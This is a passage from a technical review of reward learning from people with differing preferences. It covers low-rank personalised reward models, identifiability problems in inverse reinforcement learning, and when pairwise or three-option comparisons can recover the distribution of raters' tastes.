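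Most of the tests used a language model to play the raters. In one dataset, each of 84 simulated users had two traits, such as preferring concise or informal responses. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, the method scored 10–15% higher than a pooled model on area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well it ranks pairs. On simulated labels for PRISM prompts, using more than about six components helped little further when each new user gave 40 answers.

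The method also improved faster than its competitors as answers accumulated. Its score rose from 77% after five answers to 85% after 20, compared with 78% to 80% for VPL and 56% to 61% for PAL. (The paper describes this score as a ranking measure in one place and as a win rate in another.)

Shenfeld and colleagues then recruited 28 volunteers. The system inferred each volunteer's weights from their answers to 15 questions and used them to personalise responses from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalised response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This is good evidence that components learned from simulated raters can help real people. But the alternative was GPT-4o's original response, so the volunteers may have preferred the revisions because most people would like them, not because they were personalised.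 Showing volunteers some responses tailored to a different volunteer would have separated these two effects.

### More raters or more labels from each

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use the same weighted sum but learn the components by training a whole language model, rather than a layer on top of frozen embeddings. They also analyse how to divide a labelling budget. With $m$ raters and $n$ labels from each, the gap between a model's average loss on the training data and its true average loss is, with high probability and for large $m$, at most about

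$$\sqrt{\frac{2g}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

where $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies from one of a rater's labels to the next, $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from rater to rater, and $g$ depends on the confidence level. More labels per rater reduce only the within-rater part. Suppose the two variances are equal and the budget is 10,000 labels. The bound is then three times larger with 100 raters who label 100 pairs each than with 1,000 raters who label ten each.

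For a fixed number of labels, the bound is smallest when every label comes from a different rater. Developers shouldn't collect labels this way, because one label per rater contains no information about which tastes go together. The bound describes how well the training loss represents the population, but not whether a model can learn individual differences from the data. Barreto and colleagues assume that each new rater supplies additional labels for fitting that rater's weights.

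Barreto and colleagues ran their main experiments on simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. With ten labels from each of 500 new raters, the method predicted about 70% of their choices. Its advantage over a pooled model grew with the number of training raters and the diversity of their tastes. Refitting only the pooled model's last layer to each new rater did not improve its predictions. The researchers conclude that features learned without distinguishing raters don't capture how raters differ. But ten labels is very few for refitting a whole layer, which could also explain the result.

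A more realistic test used eight or ten existing reward models as the raters. Given 50 labels from a reward model left out of training, the method matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. However, Barreto and colleagues had kept only the examples on which at least three raters disagreed with the majority, so the test contained much more disagreement than ordinary data would.

Raters can also share parameters inside the language model. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) adjusts the reward model's parameters for each rater by a product of two matrices, one shared by all raters and one specific to that rater.

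### Inferring the weights in context

A language model can often learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use this ability to adapt to new raters. Their model reads several of a rater's labelled comparisons and predicts the label for the next one, so nobody has to fit weights for that rater.

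The theoretical result is about a very simple transformer, the type of network behind language models. Let $\phi_l$ be the difference in features between the two responses in comparison $l$, and let $z_l$ be +1 or −1 depending on which response the rater chose. The network averages $z_l\phi_l$ over the examples and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix to estimate the rater's weights. This estimate provably remains wrong for some raters, even with unlimited examples.

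For example, if there is a single feature and the responses always differ by one unit, the average of $z_l\phi_l$ approaches $\tanh(w/2)$ for a rater with weight $w$. This is 0.46 for a weight of 1, 0.91 for 3 and 0.995 for 6. Using the multiplier that is correct for a weight of 1 would therefore give an estimate of only 2.2 for a weight of 6.

Sun and colleagues prove that a simple network cannot adapt in context to new raters from binary labels alone, because it can only apply a linear correction to a curved relationship. They conclude that such adaptation is fundamentally impossible, even for expressive transformers, but their proof does not establish this. The averages for weights of 3 and 6 differ, so the labels contain the necessary information, and logistic regression would recover the weights given enough labels.

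Their solution is to add response times. Under the drift-diffusion model, dividing the average choice by the average response time gives a quantity proportional to the rater's reward difference, which removes the curvature. This raised the simple network's accuracy from 78% to 89% on simulated raters unlike those in training, but lowered it from 94% to 88% on raters similar to those in training. The averages also require several people with exactly the same reward function to answer each question, so the method still relies on types, in a different form.

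They also used data from 42 real people choosing between pairs of foods. With 16 labels from each new type of participant, using response times raised accuracy from 63% to 71%. They did not compare these results with a pooled model, and the features included each participant's own ratings of the foods, so the model already had a lot of personal information before it received any choices.

### Smaller gains with real raters

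Eldagla and colleagues ran the most careful test of whether individual weights help on real data. They split each rater's weights into a shared average $\bar w$ and a personal deviation $\delta_i$, and penalize the two separately. Setting all the deviations to zero turns the fitted model into a single reward function, so the change in accuracy shows how much the deviations contribute.

The Community Alignment experiment used 200 raters who had each labelled at least 50 pairs, with a median of 225. The full model predicted about 67% of held-out choices, three points more than the pretrained reward model. Removing the personal deviations changed this by less than a tenth of a point. The deviations also didn't improve accuracy for raters with over 200 labels, or when they were fitted without a penalty. For 60 new raters, fitting personal weights to five labels gave accuracy 1.2 points lower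 than the shared reward alone, and with 50 labels it was still half a point lower. On PRISM, a rater's own fitted reward predicted their choices no better than another rater's reward did.

Eldagla and colleagues planted personal differences in the data to test whether their method could detect them, because a method that couldn't would have produced the same results. In a simulated population of 60 people with different tastes, a person's own reward function was about 40 points more accurate for that person than someone else's. They also altered PRISM's embeddings so that two groups had opposite preferences along one direction. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with 15 labels per rater, so the method would have detected strong, simple differences in a dataset of that size.

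Eldagla and colleagues don't conclude that real raters agree, since individual preferences could be weaker than the planted ones or take a different form. Another possible explanation is that the frozen embeddings lack the features on which raters differ. The embeddings come from a reward model trained without regard to who supplied each label, and Barreto and colleagues' experiment suggests that such training can lose those features. The planted preferences can't rule this out, because Eldagla and colleagues defined them as directions within the same embeddings.

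The datasets may also hide differences between raters. Chen and colleagues argue that rigid instructions to raters remove much of the variation in preferences before anyone fits a model. PRISM's raters didn't judge the same pairs, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to simulate overlapping labels. There still seem to be individual differences left to predict, since leading reward models struggle on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of personal preferences.

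### A few types or a few dimensions

Low rank is a weaker assumption than a small number of types. $K$ components can represent any $K$ types exactly, with each rater's weight entirely on one component, so a low-rank model's success is not evidence that tastes are continuous. LoRe's largest gain on simulated raters came when nearly every rater followed just one of the ten reward models. Even in the setting Bose and colleagues call "near uniform", about three-quarters of raters would be expected to have more than half their weight on a single reward model.

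Representing a shared basis with a mixture of types is much harder than the reverse. Barreto and colleagues' simulated raters differ along 13 features, which gives 8,192 possible types. A mixture would need thousands of reward functions to describe them exactly, while a shared basis could describe them with 13 components. If people's likes and dislikes combine this freely, types are a very inefficient description.

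Types work better when a new rater supplies few labels, because choosing among four known reward functions takes less evidence than estimating five weights. According to Sun and colleagues, theoretical work by Park and colleagues from 2024 combines the two ideas by learning a shared representation of rewards and also clustering raters. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* applied a clustering algorithm from that work to 21 people who had labelled Reddit summaries. Separate reward models for two clusters predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for a pooled model. All three figures are close to chance, so they provide little evidence about whether the clusters are real.

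A shared basis does poorly for raters whose tastes lie outside the span of its components. Suppose the components measure length and formality, and a new rater cares only about humour. If funny answers tend to be informal, the fit will give this rater a strong preference for informality. The fitted reward may predict their choices fairly well, but a chatbot trained on it would produce casual answers without jokes. More labels from this rater would make the weights more precise without correcting them. A mixture has the same problem and fewer ways to approximate the rater, although a Dirichlet process mixture can add a new type.

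Deciding between types and dimensions would require fitting both to the same panel, with the same embeddings and the same validation data for choosing $K$ and $B$. The panel should have a few hundred labels per rater, with many questions shared across raters. The comparison should also include a pooled model, which might beat both. The main comparisons by Bose, Shenfeld, Barreto, Eldagla and their colleagues do not include an EM mixture.

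The most informative test would hold out some raters, reveal their labels gradually, and measure how well each model predicts the labels still hidden. If there are only a few types, the mixture should predict well after a few labels, and the shared basis should at best match it eventually. If tastes are continuous, the mixture may predict better at first, but the shared basis should do better as labels accumulate, because extra labels can refine a rater's weights but can't create a type between two existing ones. In that case, the best number of types should also keep rising as the panel grows. Likelihood would be a better score than accuracy, because a rater between two types may favour the same responses as one of them, only less consistently. Running the same test on simulated panels of both kinds would show whether the real panel was large enough to distinguish the two cases.

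## Can reward types be recovered from demonstrations?

Fitting types to demonstrations can fail even with unlimited data, for two separate reasons. It may be impossible to tell from the trajectories which ones came from the same type. And even when a type's behaviour is known exactly, many reward functions explain it. This reward ambiguity arises with a single demonstrator, so this section starts with that simpler case.

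### One policy, many rewards

Consider a commuter who decides each evening whether to spend the next day on the west or the east bank of a river. Her discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and she follows the softmax rule with a noise scale of 1. Wherever she starts, she picks each bank half the time. She may have a reward of zero for everything, but she may also have these rewards:

| Current bank | Reward for choosing west | Reward for choosing east |
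|---|---|---|
| West | 0 | −9 |
| East | 10 | 1 |

Under these rewards, choosing east always gives her 9 less reward today. But starting from the east bank gives her 10 more tomorrow, whatever she does then, which is worth 9 today after discounting by 0.9. The two effects cancel, so she is as indifferent to the choice as someone who cares about nothing.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward function that fits a given softmax policy. With a noise scale of 1, pick any number $v(s)$ for each state and set

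$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

This reward produces the policy $\pi$, and $v$ is its value function. The table comes from setting $v=0$ for west and $v=10$ for east, up to a constant. A reward function for $n$ states and $m$ actions has $nm$ numbers, but the policy gives only $n(m-1)$, because its probabilities in each state sum to one. This leaves $n$ numbers free. Machine learning researchers call a change of this form potential shaping.

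The formula also assumes that the noise scale is known. If it isn't, the strength of a type's preferences can't be determined either, as with careful and hurried raters.

### Several experts who share a reward

An impatient commuter's choices can distinguish these two sets of rewards. With $\gamma=0.5$, a commuter with zero rewards still picks each bank half the time, but one with the rewards in the table chooses west 98% of the time, since the benefit of waking up in the east now offsets only 5 of the 9 units. Cao and colleagues prove that the behavior of two experts with the same reward function generally determines that function up to a constant if their discount factors or environments differ enough.

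Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "enough" into a condition that an analyst can check. Each expert's policy gives a formula for the shared reward with an unknown value function in it. Setting the two formulas equal gives one linear equation for each state and action. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when

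$$\mathrm{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_m} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_m}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1$$

where $T^i_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in expert $i$'s environment. There are $2n$ unknown values, and one combination of them always stays free because adding a constant to the reward changes nobody's choices. In a grid of 100 cells, two experts with the same discount factor were enough when random movement affected 40% of one expert's steps and 20% of the other's. With estimated transition probabilities the rank can mislead, since a tiny error can change it, so Rolland and colleagues also give a version with a margin for error.

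The rank condition always fails if the state includes a variable that the experts' actions don't affect, such as the weather. Demonstrations then can't determine the reward, however many experts provide them. For example, a driver's routes can't reveal how much she enjoys sunshine, because her choice of route doesn't affect the weather. In a standard model of corporate investment with 400 states and an outside productivity shock, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three known features (sales, remaining capital and new investment) solved the problem, but only because the true reward had that form.

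Predicting behaviour requires weaker conditions than recovering the reward. Rolland and colleagues studied a grid with wind that changes independently of the agent's actions. Demonstrations from four experts, each facing a different wind distribution, did not determine the reward, but the reward they recovered produced the right policy under a new wind distribution. They give a separate rank condition for when a recovered reward transfers in this way.

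These results assume that the reward depends only on the state and action, as in $r(s,a)$. If it also depends on the next state, it can include a shaping term $v(s)-\gamma v(s')$, which doesn't affect the commuter's choices in any environment, however often the ferry breaks down. Changing only the environment therefore can't reveal this term, but changing the discount factor can.

The more serious difficulty for types is the assumption that the experts share a reward. The patient commuter, who picks each bank half the time, and the impatient one, who goes west 98% of the time, could share the rewards in the table. But their choices would fit equally perfectly if the first had zero rewards and the second gained 4 units whenever she chose west. With two actions and full rank, the equations provide only one check on whether a shared reward exists, and these commuters pass it. Another of Rolland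 and colleagues' experiments has 18 states and five actions, which gives 90 equations of rank 35 and therefore 55 checks. A shared reward is thus much easier to reject when the data include many actions.

### How many types a panel can separate

Recovering types from a mixed panel is a separate problem, which requires identifying each type's policy before its reward. In the motorway merge example, half the drivers brake with probability 0.7 and half with probability 0.3. In a second population, 20% brake with probability 0.9 and 80% with probability 0.4. In both populations, drivers brake half the time overall and 29% of drivers brake at two merges in a row. Two observations per driver therefore show that drivers differ, but not which pair of types is present. A third observation can distinguish the two populations, because 18.5% of drivers in the first and 19.7% in the second brake at three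 merges in a row.

Without any change in circumstances, separating $K$ types with constant probabilities takes $2K-1$ choices per person. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, show that observing people in different situations reduces this requirement considerably. Each sequence of situations (wet then dry then wet, for instance) adds its own restrictions on the same few unknown probabilities. Their earlier working paper, *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (2006), gives conditions from which one can work out the largest number of types they cover:

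| Choices per person | One situation | Two situations | Ten situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 66 |
| 7 | 4 | 10 | 286 |

These are upper limits, and the types must also respond to the situations differently enough. With three choices, two situations and three types, the condition fails if a plot of each type's probability of braking in the wet against its probability in the dry puts all three points on a line. This would happen if one type behaved exactly halfway between the other two. That is awkward, because a continuum of tastes would produce such intermediate people.

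The table assumes that past choices matter only through the current state and that the state evolves in the same way for every type. If a person's last choice directly affects the next one, or if the state evolves differently across types, the requirement rises to six periods. The proof fixes the state and action in alternate periods. The periods in between are then independent given a person's type, so they can serve as the separate choices in the simpler case. Six periods of data can therefore distinguish a driver who prefers the left lane from one who dislikes changing sides, which the pooled model failed to do.

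The proofs also assume that any state can follow any other with positive probability. Panel data on yearly job choices might come close to meeting this assumption, but a car can't reach a distant junction in one step. Applying the result to trajectories on a map therefore requires coarser states or a different proof.

### How long a trajectory has to be

Three merges per driver can be enough to estimate the types while leaving most individual drivers hard to classify. Suppose an analyst knows that one type brakes at a merge with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and sorts 1,000 drivers by whether they braked at most of their merges. About 163 drivers would end up in the wrong group with five merges each, but only one or two with 51 merges each. More drivers would improve the estimates of the types but wouldn't make any single driver easier to classify.

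*Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (Kausik, Tan and Tewari, 2022) proves that an algorithm can label every trajectory correctly with about $K^2S$ trajectories of length $K^{3/2}t_{\mathrm{mix}}$. Here $S$ is the number of states and $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ is the mixing time, roughly how long the starting point matters. These figures omit logarithms and constants that depend on how different the types are. The algorithm estimates each trajectory's transition probabilities twice, from two stretches far enough apart that the errors are almost independent. It then uses all the trajectories to find the few directions in which the types vary, discards variation in other directions as noise, and clusters the trajectories using what remains. On a mixture of two decision processes in a grid world, it reached 96.6% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for EM from random starting points.

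The theorem requires the types to have different transition probabilities for the same state and action. This is a problem for reward learning because, for example, drivers with different rewards on the same roads usually differ only in which actions they take. An analyst can meet the requirement by treating each state-action pair as one state of a Markov chain, whose transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)\,\pi_k(a'|s')$ depend on the type. This chain has more states, so the analyst needs more trajectories.

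Lee, Jedra and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains*, work out what no algorithm can avoid. To label $N$ trajectories of length $H$ without errors, $H$ times the divergence between the two most similar types must be at least of order $\log N$. If all types face the same environment, and the chain runs over state-action pairs, their long-run divergence between types $k$ and $l$ becomes

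$$\sum_s d_k(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_k(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_l(\cdot|s)\big)$$

where $d_k(s)$ is the share of time that type $k$ spends in state $s$. Going from a thousand trajectories to a million therefore only doubles the necessary length. But a difference that appears only at motorway merges contributes little if merges make up 1% of the trajectory. Lee and colleagues criticise the earlier algorithm for needing quantities that analysts often don't know, and propose one that comes close to the limit without them, although it still requires somewhat longer trajectories.

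*Markovletics* (2024) notes that counting visits to each state is enough to tell the types apart when trajectories are much longer than the mixing time and types spend their time in different states. All these guarantees are less useful for demonstrations that stop at the goal. A single drive to work never settles into a long-run pattern, so the analyst would have to link many trips by the same driver.

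### Why behaviour is the safer basis for clustering

The divergence above depends on rewards only through the policies they produce. Two types whose rewards differ only by shaping therefore have a divergence of zero, and longer trajectories will not separate them. Even with perfect clustering, each type's reward still has its own $n$ free numbers. Kasahara and Shimotsu note that once the data determine each type's policy, the remaining ambiguity is the same as in a model without types.

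Distances between fitted rewards can therefore be misleading. The patient commuter behaves the same way under the rewards in the table as under zero rewards. A third reward function, which gives 4 units for choosing west and nothing for east, makes her choose west 98% of the time. After subtracting each function's mean, the rewards in the table are 13.5 units from zero in Euclidean distance, but the third function is only 4 units from zero. Clustering by reward would group the third function with zero rewards, even though the two produce different behaviour.

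Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that error should be measured as the loss in the task the reward is used for, such as imitating a policy or planning in a new environment. Most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set (all rewards consistent with the data) and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead recommend choosing the policy, or other output, with the smallest worst-case loss over the whole set.

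EM and Dirichlet process methods already compare behaviour when they assign demonstrations to types. The risk comes later, when an analyst merges types because their rewards look similar or interprets a large difference between rewards as a conflict. Averaging the rewards is less risky than it seems, at least for planning in the same environment with the same discount factor, because a weighted average of shaping terms is also a shaping term.

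However, types that behave identically now may behave differently when their circumstances change. If the commuter were about to leave the area and stopped caring about the next day, she would go west almost every time under the rewards in the table, whereas a commuter with zero rewards would still be indifferent. Grouping by behaviour would have put these two people together, which works for predicting their current trips but not this one.

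### Using differences between demonstrators

Variation between demonstrators can also be informative if the analyst knows what the demonstrators have in common. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, considers recordings that show states but not actions, such as a video of a television changing channels. With only one viewer, the analyst can't tell whether the television is faulty or the viewer is using the remote control. If channels change at different rates for different viewers, and viewers affect the television only through the remote, the variation must come from their actions. Schur proves that when demonstrators' policies vary enough, the recordings determine the hidden actions' effects and each demonstrator's policy, up to the names of the actions. This requires at least as many demonstrators as actions.

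The result doesn't solve the problem of unobserved types, because it requires each recording to be labeled with the person who produced it. It also concerns only policies, so the reward ambiguity remains. But it suggests that these labels are worth keeping even when the recordings lack other information.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses differences in skill. The analyst declares how far each demonstrator might fall short of the best possible return, and keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. A new demonstrator can shrink this feasible set but never enlarge it. They are certain to shrink it if they spend enough time on state-action pairs that nobody has visited and their limit is tight enough. For example, if rewards are scaled to sum to one, 50 pairs have already been visited,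 and the new demonstrator spends 20% of their (discounted) time on other pairs, the guarantee requires a limit below $0.2/50=0.004$.

With enough coverage, the set can come close to the rewards that make the unseen best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. Kim and colleagues also construct cases where maximum-entropy and ranking methods stay wrong by a fixed amount, while the error bound for their own method becomes arbitrarily small. However, someone has to supply the limits, and they have to be correct.

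The method assumes one true reward and cannot detect when that assumption is false, because a constant reward satisfies every constraint and so the feasible set is never empty. Suppose an analyst treats both drivers who pass on the left and drivers who pass on the right as optimal. Every reward in the feasible set must then make the two policies equally good, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the drivers don't care which side they pass on.

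### Data that would settle the question

A convincing test would follow the same drivers through a known change in their environment, such as a bridge closure. Rolland and colleagues point out that one expert who adapts to a changing environment can replace several experts, as long as the reward stays the same. The data would need to link each driver's trips and include perhaps 50 decisions per driver at junctions where the suspected types behave differently, under varied traffic and weather. The analyst would also need travel times before and after the closure, because the calculations assume known transition probabilities.

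The analyst could assign each driver a type from trips before the closure, then use some drivers' later trips to narrow down each type's rewards. The test would be to predict the remaining drivers' later routes, which were hidden during fitting, from the types already assigned to them. The analyst should compare these predictions with those of a pooled reward function fitted to the same trips and those of a set of types with policies but no rewards. If the reward types predict the hidden routes better than both, that would be strong evidence that they describe lasting differences in what drivers want. If they beat the pooled model only before the closure, the analyst has found groups with different habits on the old roads, and their fitted rewards shouldn't guide decisions about new roads.

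## Can reward types be recovered from preference comparisons?

Comparisons avoid most of the reward ambiguity that affects demonstrations. A rater who chooses between two responses does not need to plan ahead, so under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of each choice determines the difference between the two rewards. But when each rater supplies only one label, the data identify only the average of these probabilities across the population, and very different populations can have the same averages.

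### Opposite tastes cancel out

Suppose an assistant can give a short, medium or long answer, with lengths scored −1, 0 and +1. Half the raters put a weight of +2 on length and the other half put −2. Every rater has a firm view, but for any difference in length $d$ the longer answer wins with probability

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(2d)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-2d)=\tfrac12$$

Raters who don't care about length would produce the same labels. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that this happens with any number of features. If half the raters have weights $\beta$ and half have $-\beta$, every pair splits evenly, whatever $\beta$ is.

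Opposing preferences can also go undetected when the groups differ in size. If 60% of raters have a weight of +2 and 40% have −2, the longer answer wins with probability $0.4+0.2\,\sigma(2d)$. The probability is the same if 20% have a weight of +2 and 80% don't care about length. We therefore can't tell from anonymous comparisons, however many we collect, whether 40% of raters dislike long answers or none do.

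To generalise this, let $f(\beta)$ be the distribution of weights in the population and $\Delta$ the difference between two responses' features. The logistic curve can be written as $\sigma(x)=\frac12+\frac12\tanh(x/2)$, so

$$P(a\succ b)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\int\tanh\!\big(\tfrac12\,\beta^\top\Delta\big)\,f(\beta)\,d\beta$$

Now split $f$ into two parts:

$$f^+(\beta)=\tfrac12[f(\beta)+f(-\beta)],\qquad f^-(\beta)=\tfrac12[f(\beta)-f(-\beta)]$$

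Replacing $\beta$ with $-\beta$ reverses the sign of the tanh term but leaves $f^+$ unchanged, so $f^+$ contributes nothing to the integral. Pairwise labels therefore depend only on $f^-$, the part that changes when everyone's tastes are reversed. *Nonparametric Estimation in Random Coefficients Binary Choice Models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2009) proves a version of this result without assuming logistic noise. In the 60/40 example, the labels show a surplus of raters who like length equal to 20% of all raters, but not whether the other 80% are indifferent or evenly split between liking and disliking it.

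The average weights depend only on $f^-$, so pairwise comparisons can reveal them. For two nearly identical responses, the win rate is approximately $\frac12+\frac14\Delta^\top\mathbb{E}[\beta]$. In the earlier 70/30 example, an option with a negative average reward won most of its comparisons. A version with a tenth of the effect would win only 49.5%, which correctly indicates a negative average, but distinguishing 49.5% reliably from an even split would take more than 40,000 labels. This method assumes that everyone's reward shrinks in proportion to the feature, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility of recovering the average reward in general. The spread of tastes around the average depends on $f^+$ as well, so pairwise comparisons can't determine it even with this assumption.

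### A weight with a known sign

Gautier and Kitamura show that the whole distribution becomes recoverable if everybody's weight on some feature has the same known sign. The usual example in economics is price. If all buyers dislike paying more, then a buyer with weights $\beta$ has no mirror image in the population, since a buyer with weights $-\beta$ would enjoy paying more. Nothing cancels, and

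$$f(\beta)=2f^-(\beta)\ \text{ wherever } f^-(\beta)>0,\qquad f(\beta)=0\ \text{ elsewhere}$$

The data can also contradict the assumption. In the 60/40 example, this formula accounts for only 20% of the raters, so an analyst would know something was wrong.

Chatbot responses have no obvious equivalent of price. Accuracy doesn't work because some raters prefer a flattering falsehood. A developer could perhaps create an equivalent by attaching a small, randomly chosen payment to each response, since few raters would prefer less money. However, the proof needs features that vary over an unlimited range, which rules out discrete or bounded ones. Small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can also cause large errors in the recovered distribution, so the method would need a lot of data.

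### Why a third option helps

If the assistant's raters see all three answers at once, the even split disappears. Raters who don't care about length choose the medium answer a third of the time. Raters in the population with weights of +2 and −2 choose it 12% of the time, because almost everyone prefers one extreme or the other. A rater who picks the long answer has in effect compared it with each of the other two, and the data link both comparisons to the same person.

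We can see why three options are enough by expanding the softmax rule for small rewards. With $n$ options, the probability of choosing option $i$ is approximately

$$\frac1n\Big[1+(u_i-\bar u)+\tfrac12\big((u_i-\bar u)^2-v\big)\Big]$$

where $\bar u$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of one rater's rewards across the options. With two options, both rewards are equally far from their mean, so $(u_i-\bar u)^2=v$ and the squared term vanishes. With three options it generally doesn't vanish. Averaging it over raters reveals how widely their weights vary, and higher terms contain information about the finer shape of the distribution.

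Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, prove that such choices determine the entire distribution of weights, even with one choice per person. Chidambaram and colleagues apply the theorem to raters. The theorem assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that each person follows the softmax rule, and it also requires four other conditions.

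The easiest condition to meet is that raters choose among at least three options. Another condition is that extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's moments (its mean, variance and so on) to determine it. This holds for normal, uniform and exponential distributions and for any distribution over a finite number of types, but not for a lognormal distribution.

The weights must also be independent of the features of the responses that people see. As with EM-DPO's assumption about prompts, random assignment ensures this, but ordinary chatbot use doesn't.

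The hardest condition for rater data to meet is that the features vary continuously, in every direction, around a point where all the responses score zero. The range can be small, so this condition is much weaker than the unlimited range required by the pairwise result. Chidambaram and colleagues interpret it as sufficient variation in qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. But a dataset contains a finite number of responses, and some features, such as whether an answer includes a warning, take only two values. Real data can therefore at best approximate the condition, and with thousands of features the approximation will be poor in many directions.

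Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem applies to the population of raters, not to individual raters. A developer could learn that a third of raters want short answers without knowing which ones.

### The test on simulated personalities

The earlier test of EM-DPO with one choice per rater included two simulated personalities with opposite rewards. One values openness at 3, extraversion at 2 and neuroticism at −2.5, and the other values them at −3, −2 and 2.5. A third personality values conscientiousness and agreeableness at 2 each.

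When raters chose among three phrases instead of two, EM-DPO's accuracy rose by 6.9 and 3.4 points for the two opposed personalities and fell by 1.7 points for the third. This fits the theory, since the third personality has no opposite and its preferences can still be detected from pairwise comparisons.

For one opposed personality, adding the third phrase closed only 28% of the gap to policies trained with the true labels, and for the other only 15%. Identification may not explain all of this improvement, because a choice among three phrases contains more information than a choice between two, and the K-means baseline also gained about 1.5 points on each opposed personality. The listed settings include 256 evaluation examples. If each accuracy comes from that many pairs, its standard error is about three points.

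Repeating the experiment with many more raters would better test the theory, which predicts that they would hardly help with two phrases but would bring accuracy with three phrases closer to the true-label ceiling. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this experiment, because the phrases score −1, 0 or +1 on a single trait and so their features don't vary continuously.

### Learning which preferences go together

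Pairwise comparisons can also fail to show whether the raters who like one thing also like another. Suppose half the raters value an answer with a joke at +2 and half at −2, the same is true of an answer with an emoji, and everyone values a plain answer at zero. Every pair splits 50/50 whether the raters who like jokes are the ones who like emojis or the ones who dislike them. But if raters choose among all three answers, they pick the plain one 43% of the time when the same raters like both, and 12% of the time when those who like jokes dislike emojis.

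Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, study this problem with a probit model. Raters' rewards for $n$ options follow a joint normal distribution with means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and each rater picks the option with the highest reward. For a pair,

$$P(i\succ j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{s_{ij}}\right)$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the reward difference. The win rate reveals only the ratio, so a small average difference with little disagreement looks the same as a large one with a lot of disagreement. Ten options provide 45 win rates, but the model has 53 unknowns even after fixing the origin and scale of the rewards. The paper proves that infinitely many combinations of means and covariances fit the same pairs whenever there are at least three options.

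Best-of-three choices solve the problem. If raters see options $i$, $j$ and $k$, then

$$P(i\succ j\succ k)=P(j\succ k)-P(j\text{ is best of the three})$$

because whenever $j$ beats $k$ without being the best, $i$ must come first. The choices therefore give the probability of all six rankings, and the proof shows that these determine the means and covariances of the three options up to scale. Triples that share a pair can then be put on the same scale, which extends the result to any number of options. The formula uses pairwise win rates too. With only three options, best-of-three choices alone provide two independent numbers for four unknowns, so a developer should collect some pairs or ask for complete rankings of three.

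The number of rankings needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options, which is close to the best possible rate because any method has to observe every pair enough times. 10,000 responses form about 50 million pairs, so a chatbot developer would have to describe responses by shared features instead of estimating a separate covariance for each pair. The guarantee also contains the factor $\gamma^{-24}$, where $\gamma$ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three options. This factor is nearly $5\times10^{18}$ even in the best case, $\gamma=1/6$, so the theorem is useful for understanding how the requirement grows but not for deciding how much data to collect.

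On simulated data with strong correlations and equal means, the model trained on triples predicted 79% of choices, and the model trained on pairs predicted 50%. The model trained on pairs also found correlations in data that had none.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues then used real ratings and rankings of sushi, jokes and films. They gave each model a person's ranking of four items and asked it to predict the person's choice between two others. The table shows median accuracy, in per cent, for some of the tests:

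| Dataset | Logit, no correlations | Probit from pairs | Probit from triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, everyone ranked the same items | 66 | 65 | 68 |
| Jokes | 61 | 59 | 61 |
| MovieLens, most-rated films | 59 | 55 | 59 |
| Netflix, most-rated films | 61 | 56 | 61 |

Training on triples instead of pairs improved the probit model by one to five points in all 16 tests. But the triple-trained model beat the ordinary logit model, which ignores the person's other rankings, in only one test, by two points. Trying to learn correlations from pairs clearly harms predictions, and there is only weak evidence that learning them from triples improves predictions. The researchers attribute this to differences in average popularity dominating these datasets.

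The correlations look sensible. People who liked one *Kill Bill* film tended to like the other (a correlation of 0.57), and people who liked *Memento* tended to dislike *Pearl Harbor* (−0.41). The correlations matter more when someone has to choose a set of options. The logit model's best two-item sushi menu was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to similar people. The probit model trained on triples replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, a divisive item whose fans tend to like tuna less. For menus of two or three items, the probit model's selections included the favourite of more people in the test data than the logit model's did. A developer deciding which few chatbot personalities to offer faces a similar problem.

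### Several labels from each rater

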